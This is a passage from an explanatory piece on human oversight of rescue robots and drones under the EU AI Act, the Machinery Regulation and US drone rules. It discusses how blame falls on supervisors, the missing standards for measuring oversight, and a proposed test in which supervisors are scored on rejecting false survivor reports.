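Neither European law sets a maximum number of robots per supervisor. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's 2016 rules for small drones limited each person to flying one drone at a time and required that the pilot or an observer be able to see it, unless the agency granted a waiver.

A limit of one drone per pilot is a crude measure of whether someone can supervise well, though it is easy to check. With a waiver, one pilot can run a light show in which hundreds of drones follow a fixed script, while a single drone inside a smoky building can need more attention than one person can give. The limit also doesn't account for the operator's other work, such as the survivor pictures the tunnel supervisor has to check.

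In August 2025, the agency proposed separate rules for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. These rules would shift much of the responsibility from the individual pilot to the organisation running the flights. That organisation decides how many drones to launch and how many people to employ, so it has more control over workload than the person at the screen.

### Who takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for an arrangement in which a person who had little control over an accident takes the blame for it, protecting the technology and the organisations behind it. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. After the Uber crash, prosecutors charged the operator but not the company.

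The tunnel supervisor could end up in the same position. Suppose she confirms a false survivor report near the end of a long shift, with fifteen more waiting, and the roof falls on the crew that goes in. The log records that she opened the picture and pressed "confirm", but not that someone else chose the number of robots, set the detector to accept many false alarms and left her without a second person. On paper she had every power in Article 14, including the power to reject the report.

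Article 14 places its design duties on the provider, who must identify the oversight measures before selling the system. The compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* adds that the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A supervisor who lacks the authority to withdraw a robot, or the time to exercise it, can point to a failure by someone else. This allocates responsibility better than simply telling her to pay attention.

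These duties are only a partial answer because they don't settle who is criminally liable or who pays compensation. A maker could use its compliance as a defence by showing that the supervisor had a clear display and a working override. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the draft law for putting little emphasis on overseers' responsibilities, and that uncertainty can hurt overseers after an accident. Investigators should therefore ask what a trained supervisor would probably have noticed with the same workload, display and time, because a supervisor who is compared with someone who never gets tired will nearly always seem at fault.

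### Evidence that oversight works

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system "effectively", but sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against metrics chosen in advance, to check that it meets the Act's technical requirements, including those on oversight. The provider therefore needs some evidence, but has a lot of freedom in choosing it. A test in which rested engineers all find the stop button doesn't show whether a tired supervisor would reject a robot's false report of a survivor.

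| Provision | What it requires | Evidence about the supervisor's performance |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 9 and 14 together | Effective oversight, with testing | Required in principle, with no fixed standard |
| Stop control in Article 14 | A way to halt the system safely | Tests can show that it works, but not that she will use it in time |
| Automation bias in Article 14 | A design that enables her to stay aware of it | No set measure of whether she still accepts wrong output |
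| Biometric matches in Article 14 | Separate confirmation by two people | No required rate of catching errors |
| Information under the Machinery Regulation | A complete and accurate view, with alerts | Concerns the display, not whether she understands it |
| Active supervisory function under the Machinery Regulation | A function that is switched on | None that anyone is paying attention |
| US limit for small drones | One drone per person without a waiver | None |

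The standard for training is even weaker. Since the Omnibus, providers and deployers must support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Deployers of high-risk systems still need competent overseers, so a rescue service that relied on a short general course would be taking a risk.

It would be more useful to require a test of the supervisor and the robots together. During an exercise, an instructor could mix twenty false survivor reports with real ones and count how many false reports the supervisor rejects. If supervisors typically reject eighteen when running three robots but only eleven when running ten, the maker has evidence for limiting each supervisor to well below ten robots. The Commission could include such a test in the requirements it has to add to machinery law by August 2028.
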